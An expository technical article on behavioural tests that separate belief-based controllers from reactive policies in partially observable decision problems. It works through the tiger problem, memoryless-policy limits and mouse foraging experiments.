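# Behavioural signatures that separate belief-based control from reactive policies

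## Hidden states, beliefs and policies

In belief-based control, the controller (the part of a system that selects its actions) keeps an estimate of facts it cannot observe, updates the estimate as evidence arrives, and uses it to choose actions. A reactive policy keeps no such estimate and maps current sensor readings directly to actions. A simple thermostat is reactive, while a physician who orders another test because two diagnoses remain possible is using something much closer to a belief.

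Because an observer usually sees only the actions, people who study animals, robots or trained neural networks look for behavioural signatures, which are patterns of action that one class of controllers produces and a rival class does not. Four kinds of behaviour look like signatures of belief: actions that depend on past observations, actions that gain information, graded responses to ambiguous cues, and adjustments after a surprise. Each looks persuasive until someone builds a simpler controller that does the same thing. Judging them requires exact definitions of the decision problem and of the controllers that could explain the behaviour.

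### The decision problem and the belief

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. T(s'|s,a) is the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s'. O(o|s',a) is the probability of observing o after action a leads to s'. R(s,a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards reduced by a discount factor below 1. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. The hidden state is the part of the world's state that affects outcomes but that the current observation does not reveal.

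The history is the sequence of observations and actions (o₁, a₁, o₂, and so on) up to the latest observation. Together with a prior, a probability distribution over the starting state, it is all the evidence a controller could use. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, calls this pair the complete information state. Its drawback is that it grows with every step.

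A belief condenses the history into a probability distribution over hidden states. Write b(s) for the probability of state s given the history so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b':

b'(s') ∝ O(o|s',a) Σₛ T(s'|s,a) b(s)

The sum on the right gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor O then corrects this prediction by giving more weight to states that make the actual observation likely and less to the others. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be divided by their total to make the probabilities add up to 1.

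Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four cells. Cell 3 is the goal, and the other three cells look identical to each other but different from the goal. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the robot where it is. The robot starts with equal probability in any of the three plain cells. It tries to move east and does not see the goal, so its belief over cells 1 to 4 becomes 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It tries east again, still does not see the goal, and the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The belief shifts towards cell 4 on the second move even though the observation was the same both times.

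The belief contains all the information from the history that a controller needs to choose actions. It determines the expected reward of each action, Σₛ b(s)R(s,a), and the probability of each next observation. The update formula computes the new belief from only the old belief, the action and the observation, so the same is true at every later step. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same expected future reward under every plan, and an action that is best after one is best after the other. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic. The single most probable state is not enough, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, because a controller also needs to account for how uncertain the situation is. For example, a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess.

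The belief is sufficient but not always necessary, and much of the later argument depends on this. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions under which a summary of the history is sufficient. It must determine the expected reward of each action and, together with the action, the probabilities of its own next value. They call any summary that meets both conditions an information state. The belief is one, and for particular problems simpler quantities are too. Even the belief is sufficient only if it is updated with a correct model of the world, and Hauskrecht notes that the ordinary belief over states stops being sufficient when observations or actions take effect with a delay.

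### The tiger problem

An example from Kaelbling and colleagues is small enough to work by hand and still distinguishes the classes of controller. A tiger is behind one of two closed doors and a prize is behind the other. The controller can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and it produces a sound from the tiger's side with probability 0.85 and from the other side with probability 0.15. Opening either door resets the problem by placing the tiger behind a random door, and any sound that comes with the opening is uninformative.

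Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left, starting at 0.5. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step changes nothing and the correction does all the work. After one sound from the left,

b = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second sound from the left raises the belief to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), or about 0.97. If the next sound comes from the right, the belief falls back to 0.85. Opening a door returns it to 0.5.

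Each sound from the left multiplies the odds of "left" by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number, so opposite sounds cancel exactly. The belief therefore depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other since the last reset. For example, the probability of "left" is 0.85 after one sound from the left, and also after six from the left and five from the right.

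With one action remaining, opening the right-hand door is worth 10b − 100(1 − b) on average, which is −45 at b = 0.5, −6.5 at 0.85 and about +6.7 at 0.97. Listening is worth −1, so opening that door is better only when b is above 0.9. With no fixed end and a discount factor, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the optimal policy from a starting belief of 0.5 is to listen until two more sounds have come from one side than from the other, and then open the door on the other side.

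### Controllers, ordered by what they can use

The simplest policy is the reactive, or memoryless, policy, which depends only on the current observation. A deterministic reactive policy always takes the same action after the same observation. In the tiger problem, if it listens after a sound from the left, it will listen after every sound from the left, whether that sound is the first or the tenth. A stochastic reactive policy assigns each observation a probability distribution over actions. This can help because, as Kaelbling and colleagues remark, deterministic mappings tend to get caught in loops. Sinha and Mahajan give an example in which the observation never varies and the best memoryless policy with fixed probabilities picks one of two actions about 39% of the time. They also show that randomising brings no gain for a controller with access to the whole history. The next section discusses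 how much a tiger controller loses by having no memory.

A finite-window policy uses a little more of the history. *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (2026) defines the m-step version as a function from at most the last m steps of history to an action. Such a window is generally not an information state. In the tiger problem, for example, one controller might hear left, right, right after a reset, while another hears right, left, right, right. A three-sound window is identical for both, but the right side leads by one sound in the first case (belief 0.85 that the tiger is on the right) and by two in the second (0.97). The optimal policy listens again in the first case and opens the left door in the second. A longer window has the same problem, because a longer run of alternating sounds will push the deciding sound out of it.

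A finite-state controller has a fixed number of internal states, an action for each, and a rule for moving between them on each observation. *Risk-Averse Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) uses a more general definition, in which the current internal state and the observation give a probability distribution over the next internal state and the action. For the tiger problem, five internal states are enough, one for each possible lead from two on the left to two on the right. Kaelbling and colleagues extract this controller from the solution of the belief problem, and it runs without representing the belief. When they lower the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the controller needs more internal states because it has to wait for a lead of five. They know of no general bound on the size of the optimal controller relative to the size of the problem. For some POMDPs, no finite number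 of internal states gives an optimal policy.

A belief-based controller computes b by the update formula and chooses its action as a function of b. Its memory is a point in a continuous space, and in principle it can respond to arbitrarily small differences in probability.

Up to finite-state controllers, each class in this list includes the one before it. A reactive policy is a window of length one, and any window over finitely many observations and actions can run as a finite-state controller. But some finite-state controllers depend on the past in ways that no belief-based controller would. For example, one such controller opens the opposite door whenever two sounds in a row come from the same side. It opens after left, right, right and listens after a lone right, although the belief is 0.85 in both cases. A deterministic function of the correct belief would choose the same action both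 times.

In the standard tiger problem, the five-state counter and the optimal belief-based controller take the same action after every sequence of sounds. An experiment confined to that problem therefore can't tell them apart by their actions, however many rounds it runs.

Whether a controller is reactive depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, shows that any controller with memory can be recast as a reactive one in an enlarged problem, where the memory is part of the world, reading it is a kind of sensing, and writing to it is a kind of acting. The choice of boundary also affects how real systems are classified. Fox counts as reactive a well-known Atari-playing system whose input at each step was the last four screen frames, while Sinha and Mahajan treat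 such frame stacking as the simplest case of a controller that keeps its own state. Both descriptions are reasonable, so the claim that an experiment rejects "a reactive policy" has a definite meaning only if the experimenter specifies beforehand what counts as the current observation.

### When a pattern of behaviour is evidence

The difficulty with the counter is an example of what Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call the many-to-one mapping problem. Several different cognitive processes can generate the same behaviour. They contrast "success testing", which measures whether a subject solves a task, with "signature testing", which looks for the errors, biases and other patterns characteristic of a particular way of processing information. Their preference for signatures makes sense here because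 a high score in the tiger problem is little evidence of how a controller achieved it, whereas even one case of opening a door after hearing left, right, right is evidence against the optimal belief-based policy.

However, a signature is evidence of belief-based control only to the extent that rival controllers would not produce it. We can calculate its strength with the odds form of Bayes' rule, this time applied to the observer's opinion of the controller. The observer multiplies the odds of "belief-based" against a named rival by the probability of the pattern under a belief-based controller, divided by its probability under the rival. If belief-based controllers show a pattern nine times in ten, seeing it multiplies the odds by nine when the rival shows it one time in ten, but changes nothing when the rival shows it equally often, however intelligent the behaviour looks. The calculation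 covers only the rivals someone has thought to include, so ruling out reactive policies is progress but does not rule out the five-state counter.

A mimic is a controller that shows a signature without computing the belief that observers infer from it. Mimics are also a practical concern in laboratory experiments. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) examines the two-step task, a standard test for detecting planning with an internal model of the task. In it, a first choice leads to one of several second-stage states whose chances of reward drift over time. Strategies that only respond to a state expanded to include recent events can look like such planning, and Akam and colleagues accept that behaviour alone may not distinguish the two. They discuss remedies including less training, neural recordings, and a changed task in which the link between first choice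 and second stage reverses.

Much of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish whether a system has memory, whether that memory tracks the hidden state, and whether the system computes a probability distribution.

Controllers for the tiger problem show that having memory, tracking the hidden state and computing a probability distribution are separate properties. A controller that listens three times and then opens the left door, whatever it hears, needs memory to count to three, but its count carries no information about the tiger. The five-state counter's memory tracks the hidden state well enough for optimal action, but it stores a small whole number and does no calculation with probabilities. Only a controller that runs the update formula, or an equivalent procedure, computes a distribution.

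It is harder to show that a system computes a belief than that it tracks the hidden state, and there is evidence that learned systems, as well as constructed ones, can track without computing. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig and colleagues (2023) trained a recurrent neural network, one whose internal activity carries over from step to step, to predict future reward from observations alone. The training did not require an estimate of hidden states, but the network's activity came to encode belief information if the network was large enough. This is good evidence that the network's memory tracks the hidden state. Whether the network also computes a belief depends on how strictly one defines the term. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) allows a loose definition, in which internal states need only stand for beliefs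 under an interpretation map. In such a map, an observer assigns a belief to each internal state, and the assigned beliefs must change according to Bayes' rule. By that definition the counter has beliefs too: a lead of one stands for 0.85 and a lead of two for 0.97.

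## Why a policy without memory can fall short

If every reactive policy does badly at a task and some system does well, the system must be using more than its current observation. An observer can infer this from scores alone, without looking inside the system or recording its actions. But the inference works only for tasks where reactive policies do much worse than policies with memory, and only if the observer knows how much worse.

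### Two states that look the same

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) give a small example in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. The world has two states, a and b, which produce the same observation. Action A always leads to state a, and action B always leads to state b. The reward is R for a step that changes the state and −R for a step that doesn't. The right action is therefore B in state a and A in state b, but an agent can't tell from the observation alone which state the world is in.

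This example uses R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward k steps from now is multiplied by 0.9ᵏ. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards. A reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Without the first reward, the return is 9.

A controller that knows the state changes it at every step and earns a return of 10. A deterministic reactive policy always receives the same observation, so it always takes the same action. Suppose that action is A. If the world starts in b, the first step gives a reward of 1, but the world then stays in a and every later step gives −1, for a return of 1 − 9 = −8. If the world starts in a, the return is −10.

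A policy that chooses A or B with equal probability changes the state half the time, whatever the state is, so its expected reward is 0 at every step and its expected return is 0. If the policy instead chooses A with probability p, its expected reward from the second step onwards is −(1 − 2p)², which is never above 0. Favouring one action can gain a little on the first step if the starting state is always the same, but the best possible return is still only about 0.03.

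Strict alternation (A, B, A, B and so on) does far better. If the first action is wrong, the reward is −1, but the second action and every action after it change the state. The return is −1 + 9 = 8 after a bad start and 10 after a good one.

| Policy | Return from the worse start | Return from the better start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action every time | −10 | −8 | −9 |
| Either action with equal probability | 0 | 0 | 0 |
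| Strict alternation | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Action chosen from the true state | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Singh and colleagues draw four facts from this example:

1. Giving just two states the same observation can cause an arbitrarily large loss of return. The loss here is 2γR/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, or 18 with these numbers.
2. The best stochastic reactive policy can be better than the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large amount.
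3. The best stochastic reactive policy can still be worse, by an arbitrarily large amount, than the best policy for a controller that sees the state.
4. The best policy can be non-stationary, meaning that its choice depends on the time as well as on the observation.

The losses can grow arbitrarily large because R can, and increasing R scales every return in the table by the same factor. The reward per step is therefore more informative than the size of the loss. After the first step, the deterministic reactive policy gets the worst possible reward every time, while alternation gets the best.

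The first and third facts also compare reactive policies with a controller that sees the state, and memory can't always make up for not seeing it, though in this example it nearly can. A controller that can't see the state can't expect more than 0 on the first step when both starts are equally likely, so it can average at most 9, which alternation achieves. Fox compares reactive policies directly with policies that have memory, and states that the best reactive policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory.

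### The tiger problem

The observation in the two-state example carries no information. A reactive policy also can't make use of the sounds in the tiger problem, even though each sound after listening is correct 85% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.95, as in one version listed in *POMDP Example Domains*, an online collection of test problems, listening forever gives a reward of −1 at every step and a total return of −1/(1 − 0.95) = −20.

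If a policy opens the door opposite the first sound, that opening loses 6.5 on average, because one sound gives less than the 90% certainty above which opening is better than listening.

A reactive policy that opens doors does much worse than this, because opening a door also produces a sound. That sound is random, but the policy responds to it as it would to any other. If the policy listens once and then always opens the door opposite the latest sound, it loses 6.5 on average at the first opening and 45 at every later one, for a return of about −819. One bit of memory would let it listen again after each opening, raising the return to about −74.

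Even if a reactive policy opens a door only occasionally, it will be right at most 85% of the times it does so. Favouring one door doesn't raise that limit, because the policy would be right more often when the tiger is behind the other door but wrong more often when the tiger is behind the favoured one. The best reactive policy therefore listens for ever and returns −20. After a dozen sounds the evidence is usually overwhelming, but the policy can't combine what it has heard.

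Now take the controller that opens a door once one side leads by two sounds. Let V₀, V₁ and V₂ be its expected returns when the lead is zero, one and two. From a lead of zero, any sound produces a lead of one:

V₀ = −1 + 0.95 V₁

At a lead of one, the tiger is on the leading side with probability 0.85. The next sound agrees with the lead with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and otherwise returns the lead to zero:

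V₁ = −1 + 0.95 (0.745 V₂ + 0.255 V₀)

At a lead of two, opening the opposite door is worth about 6.68 on average, and the problem then resets:

V₂ = 6.68 + 0.95 V₀

Substituting the third equation into the second, and the second into the first, gives V₀ = 2.54 + 0.869 V₀, so V₀ is about 19.4. Waiting for a lead of three makes each opening safer, but the extra listening and delay reduce the return to about 16.3.

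A controller that could see the tiger would collect 10 at every step and return 200, which is 220 more than the best reactive policy. Memory recovers about 39 of those 220 points. A controller with memory still misses the rest because it cannot see the tiger.

### Finding the best reactive policy

In both problems the best reactive policy is easy to find by hand, but this is unusual. A task with |A| actions and |O| observations has |A|^|O| deterministic reactive policies, so even a small task with 4 actions and 30 observations has about 10¹⁸.

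Littman proved in *Memoryless policies: Theoretical limitations and practical results* (1994) that finding the best reactive policy is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The corresponding yes-or-no question is whether any deterministic reactive policy meets a given target. Vlassis, Littman and Barber list this question as NP-complete in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011), meaning that it is NP-hard but a proposed policy is easy to check. They credit the result to both Littman and earlier work by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis.

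According to the blog post *how hard is rl* (2018), the proof uses 3-CNF-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part clauses such as "x or not-y or z". One construction turns each clause into a corridor of three rooms, one for each variable, and starts the controller in a random corridor. In each room the controller observes only the name of the variable and must answer "true" or "false". An answer that satisfies the clause leads to the goal, and any other answer leads to the next room, or to a dead end after the third room. Every room for x looks the same, whichever corridor it is in, so a deterministic reactive policy has to give x the same value everywhere. The policy reaches the goal from every corridor exactly when its answers satisfy all the clauses, so finding a perfect reactive policy for this task is the same as solving the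 logic problem.

The problem is still hard when the policy can choose actions at random. Vlassis and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to find the best "blind" controller, which ignores observations and draws its action from the same fixed probabilities at every step. Blind controllers are a special case of stochastic reactive policies, so finding the best stochastic reactive policy is NP-hard too.

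A particular system can still have a good reactive policy, since evolution or training may have found one. But it is hard for an observer to say what the best reactive policy could have achieved.

### The argument from performance

The argument has two premises:

1. No reactive policy has an expected return above V on this task.
2. The system has an expected return above V on this task.

The system is therefore not a reactive policy, so its actions depend on more than the current observation. The usual conclusion is that it has memory.

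The argument is valid, and in the tiger problem it shows that a controller whose true average is 19.4 is not reactive. For real systems, the first premise is the most problematic.

To calculate V, the observer needs a correct model of the task, including everything the system can sense. If states a and b in the two-state example differ by a faint smell that the observer has missed, a reactive policy that responds to the smell returns 10. The observer, who believes V is about 0, wrongly concludes that the system has memory. Errors about a sensor's reliability also matter. In a version of the tiger problem where listening is 99% reliable and opening a door produces silence instead of a random sound, a reactive policy can listen after silence and open the opposite door after a sound. It returns about 76, and no controller with memory can beat it.

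Even with a correct model, the observer has to find V, the value of the best reactive policy. If the search misses that policy, the estimate is too low, and a reactive system can exceed it and wrongly appear to have memory. Checking every deterministic policy isn't enough. In the two-state example, that would give a V of −8 at most, and a reactive policy that flips a coin would then appear to have memory.

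V may also be too high for the argument to work. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the results on arbitrarily large losses describe the worst case, and that many tasks may have good reactive policies. They tested this by learning reactive policies for four standard problems with Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that credits each reward to earlier observations and actions, giving less credit to older ones.

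In the first problem, a robot crosses a grid towards a goal and senses only the eight squares around it. The learned reactive policy needed 416 steps in total from the 46 possible starting squares, compared with 404 for a robot that always knows its position. Memory could therefore save at most 12 steps, or about 3%.

The second problem was an office with 89 states and a sensor that gave the correct reading only 70% of the time. The reactive policy reached the goal within 251 steps in 77% of trials, compared with 44.6% for the best earlier controller that planned with beliefs and 58.6% for a hybrid method. The hybrid's median time to the goal was shorter, at 51 steps against the reactive policy's 73. Both earlier controllers used approximate planning, so the result doesn't show that beliefs are useless in the office. But the reactive policy's higher success rate does show that a high score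 is poor evidence of belief-based control when V is unknown.

In the other two problems memory mattered a great deal. One was a maze of 11 squares where the robot senses only whether there is a wall to its left or right. Three squares look the same, and one of them is next to a square with a penalty. The best deterministic reactive policy moves north in all three to avoid the penalty, so in one of them the robot keeps bumping into a wall until a random slip moves it on. This policy earned 0.024 per step, while controllers that used beliefs earned between 0.11 and 0.12. In the last problem, where a shuttle carries supplies between two space stations, the reactive policy earned 1.02 per step and the belief-based controllers earned about 1.81.

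Loch and Singh then let the learner use past observations as well as the current one. With one past observation, the maze policy's score rose to 0.1124 per step, and a second did not raise it further. The shuttle policy's score rose to 1.37 with one past observation and 1.804 with two. Even where the gap is large, then, a window of two or three observations can close almost all of it, so a score near the top is not evidence that a policy uses anything more elaborate than such a window.

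The second premise is about expected return, but an observer sees only a sample of returns. In the tiger problem, a controller that opens a door after a single sound is right 85% of the time, so it has a 44% chance of being right five times in a row. If it is, it looks better over those five rounds than the careful controller, because it listens less and hasn't yet opened the tiger's door. When large losses are rare, as they are here, an observer needs a long run to estimate the expected return.

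### Where the memory is

Even if both premises hold, the memory may be outside the system. In *Learning Policies with External Memory*, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling compare this to writing a grocery list or leaving a book by the door so as not to forget it. Both actions change the surroundings so that a simple response to what is in view will later be the right one.

In one experiment, Peshkin and colleagues used a cart that travels along a row of five locations, from an unloading point at one end to a loading point at the other and back. The cart can't sense whether it is loaded, so between the ends its observation doesn't determine which way it should go. The researchers added one external bit that the cart could observe, along with actions to set and clear it. The solution is to set the bit at the unloading point, clear it at the loading point, and choose the direction of travel from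 its value. Two learning algorithms performed about equally well. Most runs settled on the shortest possible trip of 9 steps, though a few reached it and then moved away from it.

If the bit counts as part of the cart, the cart has memory. If it counts as part of the world, as in Fox's enlarged problem, the cart's policy is reactive, but the task now includes a bit the cart can write to. The best reactive policy for that task makes the trip in 9 steps, so the cart doesn't exceed V, and we can't tell from its performance whether it has memory.

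The argument fails only if the observer treats the bit as part of the world but calculates V for a world without it. This is an easy mistake to make, because many things can serve as the bit. A robot may leave tracks, and an animal waiting to choose between two doors may keep its body turned towards one of them. To avoid the mistake, an experimenter has to remove or scramble such traces between the observation and the choice, or include them in the model of the task.

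### Memory without evidence

Strict alternation beats every reactive policy in the two-state example, so by the argument from performance it has memory. This is correct, because a controller must remember its last action, or whether the step number is odd or even, in order to alternate. But the controller ignores every observation. (What beliefs an observer could assign to it is a separate question, which comes up again with finite-memory controllers in general.)

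Suppose the two-state world has a sensor that names the correct state 60% of the time, instead of observations that never vary. A reactive policy that acts on each reading gains 0.2 per step on average, for a return of 2. Alternation still averages a return of 9 while ignoring the sensor, so a return above V shows that a controller uses memory, but not that it responds to evidence.

To show that a controller uses its observations, an observer also needs to know the best return from a conformant plan, meaning one fixed in advance. In the original two-state example, alternation is such a plan and does as well as any controller can without seeing the state, so no score could show sensitivity to evidence. The tiger problem is a better test. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning* (2012) reports that the best fixed plan for a version of this problem is to listen at every step. With a discount factor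 of 0.95, that plan returns −20, the same as the best reactive policy. A controller that returns 19.4 does better than both, so it has memory and uses the sounds.

In other tasks, a controller could exceed both figures using only a clock and the current observation. To find out whether an earlier observation affects a later action, an experimenter has to compare the actions taken when the current observation is the same but the earlier one differs.

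## Dependence on past observations

If a system's actions still vary with the past when the current observation is fixed, the system is not reactive. However, many things other than beliefs can cause this variation.

### Measuring the dependence

Let O be the current observation, H the history before it, and A the action that follows. The conditional mutual information between the action and the history is

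I(A; H | O) = Σ p(h, o, a) log₂ [p(a | h, o) / p(a | o)]

where the sum covers every combination of history, observation and action. It measures, in bits, how much the history helps an observer to predict the action when the observer already knows the current observation. For a reactive policy, p(a | h, o) equals p(a | o), so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum.

If the second sound that the optimal tiger controller hears after a reset comes from the left, the first sound also came from the left with probability 0.745. In that case the controller opens the right-hand door. Otherwise the two sounds cancel and it listens again. An observer needs both sounds to predict the action with certainty, so the conditional mutual information is the entropy of a 0.745 to 0.255 split, about 0.82 bits.

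A positive value does not prove that a controller responds to its past observations. An example is the controller described earlier for the two-state world, which alternates between its two actions and ignores a sensor that is right 60% of the time. Once the controller is in step with the world, it always takes B in state a and A in state b. Past readings are evidence about the state, so they are also evidence about the action. When the current reading is "a", the controller takes B 69% of the time if the previous reading was "b" and 50% of the time if it was "a".

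A matched-history test avoids this problem by controlling the past observations. The experimenter picks two histories that end in the same observation, presents them in random order, and compares how often each action follows. In the tiger problem, a loudspeaker could play "left, left" or "right, left" regardless of where the tiger is. The optimal controller opens a door after the first sequence and listens after the second, which no reactive policy can do reliably. If the experimenter replaces the alternating controller's earlier readings with coin flips, the controller's actions stay the same and no longer appear to depend on those readings.

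### Drift, slow sensors and habit

The histories are presented in random order because, if one kind came mostly at the end of a session, when an animal is tired or no longer thirsty, the effect of the animal's condition would look like an effect of the history.

Slow changes inside an animal cause more trouble when researchers analyse a history that depends partly on the animal's own choices. Gupta and Brody (2022), in *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, simulated an animal that goes right when a noisy stimulus exceeds a criterion and left otherwise. The criterion drifted slowly at random, as it might with changes in attention, arousal or motivation. Although the simulated animal learned nothing from trial to trial, it seemed to repeat its last choice, more strongly after an error than after a success. Both effects arise because the animal favours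 one response for many trials and makes more errors while the criterion is far to one side.

Earlier researchers had proposed subtracting the apparent influence of each trial on the choice before it, since that influence can't be causal. This correction worked in this simulation, but it distorted the results when Gupta and Brody added real effects of history. After the correction, a simulated animal that repeated rewarded choices and ignored failures appeared to switch after failures. Gupta and Brody recommend fitting a model that includes both the drift and the effects of history. Choosing the earlier stimuli at random also avoids the problem, but only if the experimenter analyses every trial. If the analysis includes only correct trials, the drift can bias the results again, because it affects which trials are correct.

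A slow sensor can make a reactive system look as if it has memory. Suppose a thermostat's thermometer takes ten minutes to catch up with the air temperature. When the air reaches 20 degrees after a cold spell, the thermometer still reads lower and the heating stays on. At the same air temperature after a warm spell, the heating is off. An experimenter who treats the air temperature as the observation will find that past temperatures affect the heating, although the thermostat responds only to its current reading. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by recording the sensor's output, or by letting it settle before the system has to choose an action.

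An animal's posture can also store information about past observations, like the cart's external bit. Movement may help animals keep time, since *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* describes the perception of time as tightly linked to freedom of movement. To control for posture, an experimenter can return the animal to the same position before each choice or compare only trials with the same posture.

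Sometimes behaviour depends on a memory of past actions rather than past evidence. In *Prediction of Choice from Competing Mechanosensory and Choice-Memory Cues*, mice made decisions by touch. A classifier that used the touch signals predicted their choices well on correct trials (77%) but badly on errors (35%), and the mice had a strong tendency to repeat their previous choice. An animal can do this by remembering its last action, without estimating any hidden state.

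### Histories that lead to the same belief

A stricter test, the equal-belief test, uses the belief to decide which histories to compare. It has two parts:

1. Histories that lead to the same belief should lead to the same action, however different they look.
2. Histories that end in the same observation but lead to different beliefs may lead to different actions.

The second part uses "may" because the same action is often best for a range of beliefs. The table applies the test to tiger sequences that all end with a sound from the left. It compares the optimal belief-based controller with the two-in-a-row controller from the first section, which opens a door whenever the last two sounds agree.

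| Sounds since the reset | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Belief-based controller | Two-in-a-row controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | listens | listens |
| right, left | 0.50 | listens | listens |
| right, left, left | 0.85 | listens | opens the right door |
| left, left | 0.97 | opens the right door | opens the right door |

The matched-history test detects memory in both controllers, because each opens a door after observing "left, left" and listens after observing "right, left". Only the belief-based controller passes the equal-belief test, because the two-in-a-row controller acts differently in the first and third rows.

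The first two rows show why it can help to look beyond the next action. The belief-based controller has different beliefs in the two cases but listens in both. If the next sound also comes from the left, the controller opens a door in the first case and listens again in the second.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a similar pair of tests for worlds in which the history determines the state exactly. They check whether a model accepts the same continuations after sequences that lead to the same state, and different continuations after sequences that lead to different states. Checking only whether the next move is legal can be very misleading. In a game where players drop discs into columns 1,000 deep, a model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states without using any information about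 the board. Vafa and colleagues also trained neural networks on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, but they did badly on the paired tests, and their route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

A controller can fail the equal-belief test and still use beliefs, if its model of the world differs from the experimenter's. Suppose a controller wrongly assumes that the tiger has a 10% chance of changing sides before each sound after the first. It will give recent sounds more weight, so its belief in "left" will be 0.89 after right, left, left but 0.85 after a single left. If it opens a door only when its belief is above 0.87, it will open one after the first history but not after the second.

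Passing the test doesn't show that a controller computes probabilities either. The five-state counter passes because its count is the same whenever the belief is the same.

### A foraging task with a hidden state

In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, Vertechi, Lottem and colleagues (2020) designed a task in which many different histories lead to the same belief. A thirsty mouse can poke its nose into either of two ports, only one of which is active at a time. Each poke at the active port yields water with probability p and switches the active port with probability q. The inactive port never gives water. After a switch, the mouse must spend time travelling to the other port to get more.

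In this task, a reward proves that the port was active, so a second reward adds no information. A failure is ambiguous because the port may have switched or the mouse may have been unlucky.

The researchers compared two models of how a mouse might decide when to leave. The model they call "stimulus-bound" accumulates value. It keeps a number V, the value of the left port minus the value of the right, and updates it after each poke:

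V ← (1 − γ)V + γo

Here o is 1 after a reward at the left port, −1 after a reward at the right port, and 0 after a failure. The constant γ sets how quickly new outcomes replace old ones. Each reward on the left raises V a little, and each failure moves it back towards zero.

The inference-based model instead sets V from the belief:

V = p × [P(left active | history) − P(right active | history)]

To compute the belief, let R be the probability that the current port is inactive divided by the probability that it is active. A reward sets R to 0. If the mouse stays and the next poke fails,

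R ← (R + q) / [(1 − q)(1 − p)]

The q in the numerator and the 1 − q in the denominator allow for a switch since the previous poke. Dividing by 1 − p weights the failure as evidence, because a failure is certain at an inactive port and has probability 1 − p at an active one.

In both models, the probability of choosing the left port next is a smooth increasing function of V, with a bias towards staying because travel is costly. The models differ in how a run of rewards affects behaviour. Suppose γ = 0.2, V starts at 0, and the mouse leaves the left port when V falls below 0.1. After one reward, V is 0.2 and the mouse leaves after 4 failures. After ten rewards, V is about 0.89 and it leaves after 10 failures. In the inference-based model, R is 0 whether the mouse has had one reward or ten, so the number of rewards does not affect how many failures the mouse tolerates.

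### What the mice and people did

Vertechi and colleagues trained 18 mice for 12 days with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3. In the first three days, the mice tolerated more failures after longer runs of rewards, as the value-accumulating model predicts. By the last three days, this effect had fallen to about zero. The mice now treated histories with one reward the same as histories with many, so they passed the first part of the equal-belief test.

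The mice weren't optimal in every respect, as they seem to have stayed at a port longer than their evidence justified. A visit lasted about 7 pokes and this setting gives about 3 rewards per visit, which leaves about 4 failures. By the formula for R, the probability that the port is still active is only 1.5% after two failures in a row. A mouse that leaves too early loses about 6 seconds on a round trip, so a 1.5% risk means an average loss of less than 0.1 seconds, while another poke takes about half a second.

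A second test used visits with exactly one reward, in a setting where p and q were both 0.3. In the value-accumulating model, failures before the reward lower V, so a mouse should tolerate fewer failures after a late reward than after an early one. The slope relating failures after the reward to failures before it should therefore be negative. In the inference-based model, the reward cancels the effect of earlier failures, so the slope should be 0. The slope in 20 mice was 0.2 ± 0.06. This counts against the value-accumulating model, but it is also more than three standard errors above 0, so the reset was not exact. Changes in patience could explain the excess, because a mouse waits through more failures both before and after the reward when it is more patient.

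Vertechi and colleagues then varied the probabilities for a separate group of 20 mice and for 20 people, who played a video game with the same rules. The table shows the belief after one and two failures in each setting, and the measured change in how many failures the subjects tolerated.

| Setting | p | q | Probability port is active after one failure | After two failures | Failures tolerated, mice | Failures tolerated, people |
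|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | below 0.001 | 1.61 fewer than medium | 1.39 fewer than medium |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.015 | baseline | baseline |
| Hard | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.77 more than medium | 1.48 more than medium |

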